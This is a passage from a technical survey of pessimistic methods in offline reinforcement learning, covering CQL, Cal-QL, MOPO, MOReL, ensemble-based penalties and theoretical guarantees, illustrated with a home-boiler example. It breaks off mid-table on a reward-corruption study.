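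Experiments on five Atari games compared CQL with two Q-learning methods that lack its penalty. With 1 percent of a recorded training run, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the better of the other two, and 61 against 11 on Breakout. With 10 percent, it still led on three games but lost narrowly on Seaquest and Asterix.

Kumar and Singh also describe a test on a real robot, which had to open a drawer and take out an object. No run in the training data showed the whole task. A policy trained with CQL succeeded in seven of eight trials, and the strongest baseline based on behavioral cloning succeeded in none.

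### A floor under the estimates

Very low estimates do little harm if the policy never changes again, but they become a problem once the agent starts to learn from its own trials. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained a robot offline to pick up and place an object, then let it practice. With CQL, the success rate first collapsed, and it recovered only as the Q-values rose from far below the true returns to their proper scale.

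Suppose the learned heating policy picks setting 6, which is truly worth 10, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to −20. On the first night of practice, the controller tries setting 9 and measures its true value of 2. Since 2 is higher than −20, the next update moves the policy to setting 9, even though it is worse. CQL had ranked the settings correctly from the log, but the ranking fails when a measured value is compared with estimates on a lower scale.

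Cal-QL sets a floor. It takes a reference policy, in practice π_b, whose value V_ref(s) anyone can compute by adding up the rewards that followed in the log. The penalty then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Once Q is below V_ref, the maximum equals V_ref, which doesn't depend on Q, so the downward push stops. Here V_ref is 4.12, the value of the family's habits, so the estimate for setting 6 stays near or above 4.12 and a setting measured at 2 can't displace it. The floor protects only against actions worse than the reference, so a mediocre setting worth 5 could still displace setting 6.

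Across eleven tasks involving mazes, a kitchen and robot hands, practice raised average scores from 42 to 71 for CQL, from 50 to 69 for IQL, and from 44 to 90 for Cal-QL. On the pen task, however, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. A variant that switched off the penalty when practice began fell from an average of 42 to 29.

The floor matters mostly when the data is narrow. In a medium ant maze whose log contained only runs from one start to one goal, plain CQL's performance dropped at the switch to online training and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied data from the same maze, the two performed alike because CQL's estimates were already above the floor. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, where many datasets are broad, CQL scored slightly higher, 96 to Cal-QL's 90.

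*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) changes the Bellman target instead of the penalty. The target follows the recorded trajectory for several steps before relying on a value estimate, so the learned values converge closer to those of the behavior policy π_b. Kim and Oh report better D4RL scores and less excessive pessimism than with one-step methods.

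### Lower values for unseen states

CQL applies its penalty only in states that the log contains. This is enough during training, because every Bellman target is computed at a recorded next state. But the trained policy can still reach states outside the log, as can a policy trained with a behavior constraint.

*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends the penalty to states. Its method, PessORL, keeps the CQL loss and adds a second soft maximum, this one over states, with its own weight ε. The added term lowers the value of states that look unfamiliar and raises the value of recorded ones. PessORL judges familiarity by training several models to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree. Other methods subtract this kind of uncertainty estimate directly. The soft maximum mostly affects states with high values, so misjudging the familiarity of a low-valued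 state does little damage.

The agent should avoid unfamiliar states and return to familiar ones if it enters them. If a state with little data coverage is assigned a lower value, the Bellman update also lowers the value of the actions that lead there, so the agent is less likely to choose them. Recovery is less certain. In an unfamiliar state, the policy compares the values of the available actions, and lowering them all by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Whether the action that leads back to familiar states ranks highest depends on how the network generalizes.

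Li and colleagues prove that the method's estimate of the policy's value is below the true value in every state if ε is small enough relative to α and the rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly. They also prove that unfamiliar states get lower values on average than recorded ones if ε is large enough. Raising ε to get the second guarantee may therefore require raising α to keep the first.

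In their most direct test, the agent trained on about a thousand expert runs through a maze, all from one start to one goal, and was then tested from random starting points. PessORL beat CQL and the other baselines in both versions of this maze, with three seeds. It also beat CQL on fifteen of sixteen locomotion datasets, for example by 76 to 63 on data from a half-trained hopper, though many margins were smaller than the spread between runs. But on expert data for the simulated cheetah, PessORL scored 71, compared with 80 for CQL and 94 for plain behavior cloning. Li and colleagues attribute PessORL's lower score to overly conservative value estimates.

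### When caution becomes imitation

Suri and Shkurti, in *On Overconservatism in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem, trace part of it to inaccurate approximations in the method, and propose a feedback controller that adjusts the value estimates. The simplest cause, though, is an α that is too large. Kumar and colleagues show that, in a table, the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximizes estimated return minus a penalty proportional to α·d. So CQL does constrain the policy after all, through the values. For the log with the rare good setting, treating each hour as a separate decision, the best policy picks setting 6 with probability 0.02 + 0.0588/α, up to a limit of 1:

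| α | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of setting 6 | 100% | 61% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Average value | 10 | 7.65 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.13 | 4.12 |

At α = 50 the controller has learned to copy what the family does. The right α also depends on the units of the reward. If the rewards were in cents instead of euros, every value would be a hundred times larger, and α = 1 would restrict the policy only as much as 0.01 does now.

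Robot experiments show the same pattern. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried values of α from 0 to 50 on two tasks. At 50, CQL behaved much like behavioral cloning, and at 10 the results were already poor. At 0.01 or below, the penalty no longer prevented catastrophic overestimation. However, α made comparatively little difference in *Unified Off-Policy Learning to Rank* (2023), whose method learns to order search results from logged clicks.

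CQL can also adjust α during training. The user sets a threshold τ for the gap between the soft maximum of the Q-values and their average on recorded actions, and α rises while the gap exceeds τ and falls otherwise. In the medium ant maze with varied data, this raised the success rate to 53 percent, from 21 percent with α fixed at 5. But the results depend on τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes grew into the millions and the Q-values fell to about minus one million. With τ = 10, the values on human demonstrations sometimes diverged to above a million, while τ = 5 worked. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) found no benefit from automatic tuning and suggests that α may be why CQL failed on the paper's tasks with many joints.

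As with behavior constraints, most researchers choose α by running the policy. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for a fixed α. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), which mainly asks whether the amount of pessimism limits generalization at all, tried 0.5, 5 and 10 and kept the value that performed best in training and validation environments. Nakamoto and colleagues tried four values on their picking task and chose 5 for the offline phase and 0.5 for practice.

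Kumar and colleagues chose τ without running any trials, by looking only at the Q-values predicted for recorded actions. This is enough to reject settings that produce Q-values of a million or minus a million, but not to choose between two settings that produce sensible ones. In the boiler log, the predicted value is 5.9 with α = 0.1 and 4.3 with α = 1. Both predictions look plausible, but the first policy actually earns 7.65 and the second 4.47. Picking the α with the higher prediction would be right here, but the prediction always rises as α falls, so that rule would always select α = 0, which gives no protection against overestimates.

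## Penalties for estimated uncertainty

CQL lowers an action's value according to how rarely π_b chose it, but the result of a rare action can still be easy to predict. If each step on the boiler dial adds half a degree an hour, a program with data on settings 1 to 6 can make a good guess about setting 7. Both CQL and behavior constraints discourage the program from acting on that guess. Other methods estimate how uncertain the program's predictions are for an action and subtract a penalty proportional to that uncertainty, so an unfamiliar action gets only a small penalty if its result is predictable.

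In a table, the number of rows for each action gives a simple measure of uncertainty. Continuous sensor readings almost never repeat, so these methods usually train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where rows are plentiful, but the networks extrapolate differently where there are none, so the spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

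### From disagreement to a penalty

Suppose five networks predict the indoor temperature one hour ahead on a freezing night:

| | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Standard deviation | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 4 (recorded) | 18.9, 19.0, 19.0, 19.0, 19.1 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Setting 9 (never used) | 19, 21, 22, 23, 25 | 2 | 7 |

The penalty subtracts λ times the standard deviation from each reward. With λ = 1.5, setting 4 scores 4.9 and setting 9 scores 4, so the controller chooses setting 4. With λ = 0.5, they score 4.97 and 6, so it chooses setting 9. The controller prefers setting 4 once λ exceeds about 1.03. Someone has to choose λ, as with CQL's α.

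### Planning with a reduced reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply such a penalty to an agent that plans in a learned model of the world. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) trains an ensemble to predict the next state and reward. Starting from recorded states, it lets the policy act inside this model for a few steps and replaces each predicted reward r̂ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

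where u is the estimated uncertainty. It then trains the policy with SAC on recorded and simulated rows together. Because the policy visits new states inside the model, the penalty also covers unfamiliar states.

The guarantee assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error and that λ is large enough to convert that error into lost return. Under those assumptions, a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return η. MOPO selects the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return. Compare it with any other policy π, and let ε_u(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the model. The penalty lowers π's return by λε_u(π), and the model may already underrate π by the same amount, so

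$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

MOPO's policy therefore does about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. These policies should include π_b, since the model learned from data that π_b collected.

For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory gives λ = 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel nearly all of the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ, and their u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. It is also an odd measure of ignorance, because a network's predicted spread mainly describes how much outcomes vary by chance. The method would also penalize an action with thousands of recorded but erratic outcomes, which is closer to risk aversion than to pessimism.

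Still, the penalty helped most where the agent had to leave the data. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" learning to run forward, and recalculated the rewards for new tasks. The cheetah now had to jump while running, and the ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. They compared several penalties on these tasks and on ordinary running:

| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
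|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error, from the simulator | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

MOPO outscored every run in the data, the best of which scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the angled run. It still worked when the ant had to run at 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and 90. On ordinary running, the penalty made no difference to the average score. The −981 figure is also noisy, with a standard deviation of more than 5,000 between runs.

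MOPO can also fail when the data already contain good behavior. On a mix of expert and weaker runs of the hopping robot, it scored 24, while behavior cloning scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this failure to match an expert in the data as common, even though well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen λ should in theory allow only safe improvements on π_b.

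### A state with no way out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. If the agent takes an unknown action while planning, the model sends it to an absorbing state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step from then on. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty totals 99. A policy trained in this model learns to avoid unknown pairs, even if a brief detour through them would lead somewhere good. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer penalty may have the advantage of allowing such detours.

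By definition, a pair is known only if somebody can *guarantee* that the model's transition probabilities there are within a distance α of the true ones. A pair can thus count as unknown although the model happens to be right about it. With rewards between −1 and 1, and leaving aside errors about the starting state, a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its true value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

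which is 19,800α at γ = 0.99. All values lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if α is below about 0.01.

In the other direction the gap can be much larger, because the planning model gives a low value to any policy that soon reaches an unknown pair. The resulting loss depends on when the best policy would first reach such a pair. The corresponding term in the bound allows a loss of 181 if that happens at step 10 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500.

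The practical version of MOReL trains four networks, measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state-action pair, and treats the pair as unknown if that distance exceeds a tuned threshold. In Kidambi and colleagues' learning curves, the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose substantially above its true value. Planning without the halt state often worked at first, but after a few hundred updates the policy could deteriorate quickly as it exploited the model's errors. On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, MOReL's average score was 64, compared with 55 for CQL and 37 for MOPO.

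Researchers still use MOReL's construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs when they enter unknown regions and shows that this amounts to planning with a MOReL-style absorbing state. This state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward, which deters the agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's pessimistic model as parts that one framework can combine.

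### The lowest of many values

An agent can also measure uncertainty in its action values directly, without a model of the world. SAC normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduces SAC-N, which differs only in training N Q-networks and using the lowest estimate, both in the Bellman target and when improving the policy.

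Taking the minimum of the networks' estimates works like subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below, and the lowest of 500 is about 3.04 below. Going from ten networks to 500 therefore only roughly doubles the penalty.

SAC-N beat CQL on various locomotion datasets, but it needed 500 networks on one dataset for the hopping robot. This may help explain why taking the minimum of twenty networks' estimates still overestimated returns so badly in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably.

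An and colleagues traced the cost to networks that resemble each other too closely. Suppose three Q-networks all value setting 6, a recorded action, at 10. Their slopes determine what happens three settings higher:

| Slopes per setting | Values at setting 9 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 12.7, 13, 13.3 | 13 | 12.7 |
| −1, 1, 3 | 7, 13, 19 | 13 | 7 |

In the first row, the lowest estimate still exceeds 10, and the controller switches to setting 9 without any evidence for it. In the second row, it stays with setting 6. When an action has several dimensions, as with a robot's joints, the agent can move outside the data with hardly any penalty if the slopes agree in even one direction.

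EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term to the loss that pushes the networks' slopes apart at recorded actions. It needed about a tenth as many networks as SAC-N. On the hopping robot's datasets, SAC-N used 200 to 500 and EDAC about 50 or fewer. But part of the disagreement now comes from the loss function and gives no information about the boiler. When the networks have different slopes, their estimates differ more the further an action is from the data, so EDAC's penalty probably works partly as a penalty on distance.

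### Targets that the networks share

SAC-N computes one pessimistic target and trains every network toward it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found that sharing targets this way can turn the uncertainty penalty into a bonus.

The cause is that raising a network's value for one state-action pair can lower its value for another. Suppose that raising the target for pair B by 1 lowers the estimate for pair A by 0.9, and that before any backup the networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 at A and 2 at B. With shared targets, the penalty lowers B's target by 2, which raises the estimate for A by 1.8. A's own penalty subtracts only 1, so the estimate for A ends up 0.8 too high. If each network instead follows its own target, its error at B carries over to A. With independent errors, the standard deviation at A is then the square root of 1² + 1.8², or 2.06. The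 algorithm subtracts this at the end, and since a standard deviation can't be negative, the subtraction can't raise the estimate.

For infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the two procedures differ in this way. They also simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions and discarded those in which the values diverged. In 221 of the remaining problems, shared targets gave at least one state-action pair a bonus.

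MSG trains each network on its own target, then improves the policy on the mean of their value estimates minus four or eight standard deviations. In the two large D4RL ant mazes, it scored 73 and 71 with 64 networks, and 47 and 58 with four. IQL had scored 40 and 48. Versions with shared targets, which differed by two lines of code, failed completely in the ant mazes.

The locomotion results are harder to reconcile with those for SAC-N. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that using the shared minimum of 64 networks instead of four reduced performance on seven of twelve datasets, whereas An and colleagues got better results with more networks. The two groups used different implementations, and neither result shows how large an ensemble should be.

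Training 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less compute, but they were unreliable in the ant mazes and failed at most settings. Even separate networks struggled with narrow data, such as a record of expert runs only. Ghasemipour and colleagues think this is because networks trained without examples of bad actions can't predict how bad those actions would be. They add a CQL-style penalty in such cases.

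### Does the estimate track the error?

In a simulator, researchers can compare a penalty with the model's actual error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this in two ways. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on others from the same robot. They also trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the simulator. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order and 0 means no relation:

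| Penalty | Cheetah, other datasets | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the other networks | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

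The first three penalties contain information about the error, but on the cheetah they lose a good part of that information when the policy exploits the model, which is when they matter most. Their linear correlations with the error are even lower, between 0.4 and 0.7, so no single λ turns the penalty into the right amount of caution everywhere.

A correlation between penalty and error also averages over many cases, and because an optimizer searches for exceptions, a single large overestimate with a small penalty can mislead it. Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties can be small even far from the data. Small penalties there let the agent benefit from a model that extrapolates correctly, but they are dangerous when the model is wrong.

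Some later methods use CQL-style penalties inside the learned model instead of estimating model uncertainty, with better reported results. Lu and colleagues think it is unclear whether poor calibration, implementation details or the pessimistic model itself explains the improvement.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, February 2026) uses an ensemble that needs no extra networks, the two Q-networks that most algorithms already train. It estimates uncertainty as half the gap between their two values and subtracts this from the mean, which gives the lower of the two. It also introduces an auxiliary policy that moves each of the learned policy's actions a short way in the direction that raises this lower bound. Training then uses the moved actions, and the permitted distance shrinks to zero as training proceeds.

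Adding this to TD3+BC reduced the average error of the value estimates from 133 to 17 on the medium-quality cheetah data, compared with 36 for CQL. In a large ant maze, the error fell only from 111 to 64, about the same as CQL's 66. Total scores rose from 678 to 703 on locomotion and from 164 to 426 in the ant mazes, although scores on a few tasks fell slightly.

These results show that the values became more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues do not test whether the gap is large where the error is large. Two networks can give similar values by chance. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, half the gap is less than a tenth of the errors' true standard deviation in about 11 percent of cases.

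### Agreement on a wrong answer

Adding networks makes accidental agreement rarer, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose the boiler has a safety cutoff that shuts off the burner above setting 7. The log holds 1,000 rows, spread evenly over settings 1 to 6, in which each step up in setting adds half a degree an hour and the readings scatter around that trend by half a degree. Straight lines fitted to many random resamples of this log all predict a rise of about 4.5 degrees at setting 9, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The true rise is zero, so a penalty of ten standard deviations would take only half a degree off an error of 4.5. With a hundred times as many rows from the same six settings, the spread would shrink to 0.005 and the error would stay the same.

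Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but networks with the same architecture and data can also share a bias. Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021) write in *PEBL* that ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty well as long as every member learns a different function where data are thin. To encourage this, they give each network its own random function as a prior. Training overrides the prior where there are data and leaves it in place elsewhere. This would widen the spread at setting 9, but how much would depend on the random functions the designer chose.

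*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimistic Value Priors* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) starts from the belief that values are low and lets data raise them, so a value with little data behind it stays low even without disagreement between networks. The results are preliminary, and the method must still estimate how far evidence about one setting applies to another.

An uncertainty penalty protects an agent only where the agent can detect that its model may be wrong. MOReL's definition of a known pair would handle the cutoff correctly, because nobody could guarantee the model's accuracy at a setting the family never used. But the working version treats a pair as known unless its four networks disagree. If they all extrapolate the same line, it will treat setting 9 as known. Raising λ in MOPO would do little good either, because λ would multiply an uncertainty estimate close to zero.

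## What pessimism guarantees and what it takes from the data

If the margin of error is valid, a pessimistic learner can lose only a limited amount, and a short argument shows how much. The simplest case is a single choice among options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with no later states to consider. After N independent trials of an option, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from the true mean, gives the margin

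$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within this distance of the observed average. At δ = 0.05, two options with very different records compare as follows:

| | Trials | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Option B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

A learner that compares averages picks B, while a pessimistic learner, which compares lower bounds, picks A. B's two perfect results are weak evidence. An option that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability will give two 1s in two trials a quarter of the time, and if twenty such options are tried twice each, there is a 99.7 percent chance that at least one looks perfect. If B's record stayed perfect, its lower bound would pass A's at B's tenth trial.

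This margin holds for one option at a time. To make it hold for k options at once, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) puts k inside the logarithm, which becomes ln(2k/δ). The margin grows slowly with k, so with a thousand options A's would increase only from 0.04 to 0.07.

### The loss against any other policy

Let f(π) be the true value of a policy π, f̂(π) its estimate, and b(π) a margin at least as large as the estimate's error. A pessimistic learner ranks policies by L(π) = f̂(π) − b(π), which never exceeds f(π), and picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. Now compare π̂ with any other policy π:

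$$\begin{aligned}
f(\pi)-f(\hat\pi) &\le f(\pi)-L(\hat\pi) && \text{because } L(\hat\pi)\le f(\hat\pi)\\
&\le f(\pi)-L(\pi) && \text{because } L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi)\\
&\le 2\,b(\pi) && \text{because } \hat f(\pi)\ge f(\pi)-b(\pi)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line bounds the loss against π by the amount the learner underestimates π. The largest overestimate, which dominated the loss in Buckman and colleagues' inequality, no longer appears because L never overestimates. MOPO's guarantee has the same form, including the factor of 2.

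Suppose a third option, C, has 5,000 trials and an average of 0.59. Its lower bound is 0.57, so the learner prefers it to A, although A's average is higher. This choice may be a mistake, but A's true mean is at most 0.64 and C's is at least 0.57, so the learner loses at most about 0.07 by choosing C, which is within the inequality's bound of 0.09.

The same steps give a bound for a greedy learner, which goes by the estimates alone, and for an optimistic one, which adds the margin instead of subtracting it:

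| Rule | Picks the policy with the highest | Loss against π is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | f̂ | b(π) + b(π̂) |
| Optimistic | f̂ + b | 2b(π̂) |
| Pessimistic | f̂ − b | 2b(π) |

The optimistic learner's loss depends on the margin of error of the option it picks. An offline learner cannot shrink that margin by trying the option. Both the greedy and the optimistic rule tend to pick options with wide margins, because chance can inflate those options' estimates the most.

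The pessimistic bound is the only one that doesn't contain b(π̂). If the data cover one good policy well, the loss relative to that policy is small, even if the data cover other policies poorly. As with MOPO, the comparison policy can also be π_b, so a pessimistic learner should do at least nearly as well as the people it learned from.

### Errors along a sequence of decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to tasks with H steps. They first split the loss into parts. For a single choice, with π* as the best policy, the split is

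$$f(\pi^*)-f(\hat\pi) = [\hat f(\hat\pi)-f(\hat\pi)] + [f(\pi^*)-\hat f(\pi^*)] + [\hat f(\pi^*)-\hat f(\hat\pi)]$$

The last bracket can't be positive if π̂ has the highest estimate. The middle bracket averages zero when the estimates are unbiased, because π* doesn't depend on the data. The first bracket would also average zero if the learner had picked π̂ using a different dataset. But the same rows that made an option's estimate too high also led the learner to pick it. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, and it is the optimizer's curse again. Subtracting a valid margin from every estimate makes the first bracket zero or negative.

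Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. At each step h it estimates the reward of a state-action pair plus the value of the next state, and subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a). It then cuts the result off at zero and at the largest total reward still obtainable. Suppose that with probability at least 1 − ξ the penalty is at least as large as the error of this estimate, in all states, for all actions and at all steps. With the same probability, the policy's loss is then at most

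$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation covers only the states and actions that π* would visit. If π* incurs a penalty of 0.01 in each of 24 hours, the loss is at most 0.48 out of a possible 24, however large the penalties are for other states and actions in the house.

The difficult part is constructing a valid Γ. Jin and colleagues do this for worlds in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of rows for that pair. If pairs share features, an untried action can have a small penalty, as long as the recorded actions cover its features. That small penalty is correct if the world is linear, but for the boiler with the safety cutoff, the penalty for setting 9 would again be too small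 and the guarantee would not apply.

When the data cover the path of π* well, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in linear worlds, except by factors that depend on d and H.

They describe their assumption about the data as minimal, and it does allow the recorder to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, and does not require exploration. But the recorded rewards and next states must come from the same environment in which the policy will act, and must depend only on the recorded state and action.

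### How much coverage is enough

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with one number. Let d*(s, a) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the best policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ(s, a) the pair's share of the data. The coefficient C* is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{*}$$

holds for every pair. If the best policy itself produced the data, C* is 1. In the boiler log where the best setting appears in 2 percent of the hours, it is 50. Older theory required the same ratio to stay bounded for *every* policy, which fails as soon as the family leaves a single setting untried.

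For a single choice, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's loss is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\ln(2k/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N now counts all rows in the log and must be at least 8C* ln(1/δ). With ten settings, C* = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.35 for 10,000 rows and 0.035 for a million, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The greedy rule has no such guarantee. For any log of at least 500 rows, the paper constructs a problem in which the best option makes up more than 90 percent of the log and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The loss comes from options that appear in the log only once or twice, with lucky results.

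Pessimism is not always the best response to such data, however. If the best option fills more than half of the log, a learner can copy the most frequent choice, and its expected loss falls exponentially with N. If the best option has two thirds of 100 rows, for example, copying loses less than 0.003 on average, whereas the pessimistic bound for ten options is still 0.6. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of δ makes the pessimistic rule optimal both when the best option fills more than half of the log and when it doesn't. But copying fails badly when the most frequent choice is not the best one, as in the log where the family used setting 3 for 98 percent of the hours and setting 6 was better.

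With two or more states and one decision in each, this weakness disappears. The pessimistic rule's loss is then of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{*}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

for S states, up to logarithms. At C* = 1 only the second term remains, and the rule matches behavior cloning. As the data get worse, the first term takes over. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors anywhere in the range, and the learner doesn't need to know C*. That is a strong result, because in practice nobody knows how good the recorded behavior was.

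For long sequences, the guarantees require impractically large datasets. With 1,000 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound guarantees a loss below 1 with about 20 trillion rows, and the corresponding lower bound implies that no method can achieve this with fewer than about a billion in the worst case. Benchmark datasets with a million rows often produce good policies, so typical problems must be much easier than the worst ones. The theorems are useful mainly for showing what the loss depends on.

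### The case for greedy and optimistic rules

The pessimistic bound in the table of rules looks better than the other two, but Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that the usual worst-case standard cannot tell the rules apart. They study a single choice among k options, where option i has n_i trials, and consider every rule that picks the highest value of

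$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{z}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here μ̂_i is the option's average. A negative z makes the rule pessimistic, a positive z makes it optimistic, and z = 0 makes it greedy. No rule can guarantee a loss much below 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of times the least-tried option was tried. Every rule whose z stays within the usual confidence margin, on either side of zero, comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

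The example shows why. B's true mean could be 1.00 or 0.04. In the first case the pessimistic learner loses 0.40 by choosing A, and in the second the greedy and optimistic learners lose 0.56 by choosing B. These losses are possible because B has only two trials. More generally, each of the three bounds in the table is at most twice the widest margin, so the three rules rate about the same when judged only on the worst possible problem.

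A finer standard compares a rule's performance on each problem with the best that any reasonable rule can do on that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule meets this standard in the offline setting, even approximately. For any rule, there is a problem on which another rule, equally good in the worst case, does far better, and the ratio between their losses grows without limit as the data grow.

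Which rule does better depends on what the log covers. The pessimistic rule does well if the log covers some good option, whereas the optimistic rule does well if the log covers all the options worse than some good one, because it can then rule them out. Simulations with 100 options confirmed this, with the pessimistic rule winning when the recorder had mostly chosen the best or tenth-best option and the optimistic rule winning when the recorder had hardly tried the best ones.

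The second pattern arises only when the data are collected in an unusual way. Suppose someone picks five of ten options at random, tries each of those many times, and tries each of the others once. The optimistic rule has the better bound only if those five are the five worst, which is one of 252 possible selections. In simulations of this kind, each rule won half the time with two options, and as the number of options rose, the pessimistic rule won on a growing share of problems, approaching all of them.

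Xiao and colleagues also give a criterion that does favor pessimism. They divide the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, even if you already know which option is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

This answers the objection only for those who accept the weighting. If the best option has two trials, its value is hard to estimate, so the criterion allows a large loss in exactly the case where pessimistic learners incur one. The theorems of Jin and colleagues and of Rashidinejad and colleagues involve a similar choice, since their bounds become weak or empty when the data miss the best policy. The remaining argument for pessimism is that people rarely record only their worst options, and that in a hospital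 or a heated house a missed improvement usually does less harm than a bad experiment. Where neither of these circumstances holds, theory gives no general reason to prefer pessimism.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A guarantee about reward should be worthless if the rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL, IQL and ATAC, which trains a policy against the most pessimistic value function that roughly fits the data.

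For the hopping robot, whose true reward rises with forward speed and with staying upright, ATAC scored as follows on the usual scale, averaged over ten seeds:

| Source of the data | Average in the data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
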